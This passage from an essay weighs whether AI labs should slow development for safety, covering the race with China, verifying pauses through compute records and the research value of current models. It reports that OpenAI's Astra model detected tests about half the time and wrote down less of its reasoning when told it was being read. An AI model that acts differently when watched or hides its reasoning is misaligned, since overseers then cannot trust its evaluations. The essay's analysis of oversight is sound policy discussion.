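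US President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation is easy to understand, because Amodei wants China to join a global agreement but also wants tighter restrictions on its access to chips.

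Critics at home suspect a commercial motive. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its position. Such rules might well have that effect, since large labs can afford evaluators and safety cases more easily than small ones, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only above a high capability level. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) asks for national requirements that depend on capability.

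### Whether rivals would catch up

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma. They may all prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better commercially by continuing, whatever the others do. An agreement removes this incentive if the labs can enforce it. When all American labs slow down together, none falls behind the others, and the lead that matters is their lead over labs outside the agreement.

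Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs slowed down together, they could therefore gain six to 12 months before a Chinese lab caught up. That is far more than any of them could gain alone, but it barely reaches the lower end of the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from slowing down Chinese labs, either by agreement or by restricting their access to chips. Chinese labs might also slow down a little without either measure, if part of their progress comes from copying American models.

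A lab can also make its restraint depend on what rivals do. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic release no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic would have given up only the part of its lead that it didn't need to stay ahead. It released Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

Slowing down may hurt labs less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how investors judged the delay. Amodei has written that Anthropic gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic remained one of the leading labs even after losing much of its lead.

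### Checking that a pause is real

An agreement to slow down is only as reliable as each lab's ability to check on the others, and so far outsiders have mostly had to take the labs' word. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and outsiders won't see the new start date either. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The delay is probably real, since a false statement there would carry legal risk, but the prospectus can't show what the company did with the time.

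An inspector who checked only the Astra runs in OpenAI's August data would have seen allocation fall by more than half, even though total compute across all models hardly changed. Evaluators therefore need records of all the lab's chips, sorted by model and purpose, and must check for themselves whether jobs labelled as safety research really are. Anthropic's 14-day rule is also vulnerable to mislabelling, because the company decides which work counts as safety work.

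Embedded evaluators could see most of this if they had the access Amodei described. Zvi finds that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect research secrets. Labs could give evaluators raw compute records without revealing the methods being tested. Those records would be enough to detect a forbidden training run, but judging whether a safety case is sound would take much more information.

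Checking a foreign lab is even harder, since it has no reason to admit American evaluators. A global agreement would probably have to start with things outsiders can count without reading research, such as large data centres and chip purchases. Counting these could help enforce a limit on very large training runs, but not on algorithmic progress in small ones.

### Whether safety work needs the newest models

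A pause gives safety researchers more time with current models, but the failures that matter most may appear only in stronger ones. If so, researchers could spend a year fixing problems that the next model doesn't have and miss the new ones. The weak-to-strong methods that worked on small models and then failed in production training are a reason to take this risk seriously.

Amodei replies that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The case of OpenAI's Astra model supports this. According to 80,000 Hours, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers had a strong model with an urgent, unsolved problem,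 and they needed more time to study it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, it still matters how long they have before the next generation arrives. Their experiments take time to run, and humans need time to check their work, which limits how much of it a lab can trust.

The objection does apply to pauses that take the newest model away from everyone. OpenAI's August restrictions came close to doing this, because safety jobs on Astra also had to wait for secure environments. A lab could avoid the problem by preparing those environments before the model is ready, then letting safety teams work in them while capabilities teams wait.

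A lab may learn more from three one-month pauses, each after a modest gain in capability, than from a single three-month pause, and the shorter pauses use up no more of its lead. This is because researchers will probably find the most obvious problems with a new model in the first few weeks, and fewer in each month after that. Security upgrades and agreements with governments, however, need a longer stretch of time than short pauses can provide, and they don't depend on having a newer model to study.
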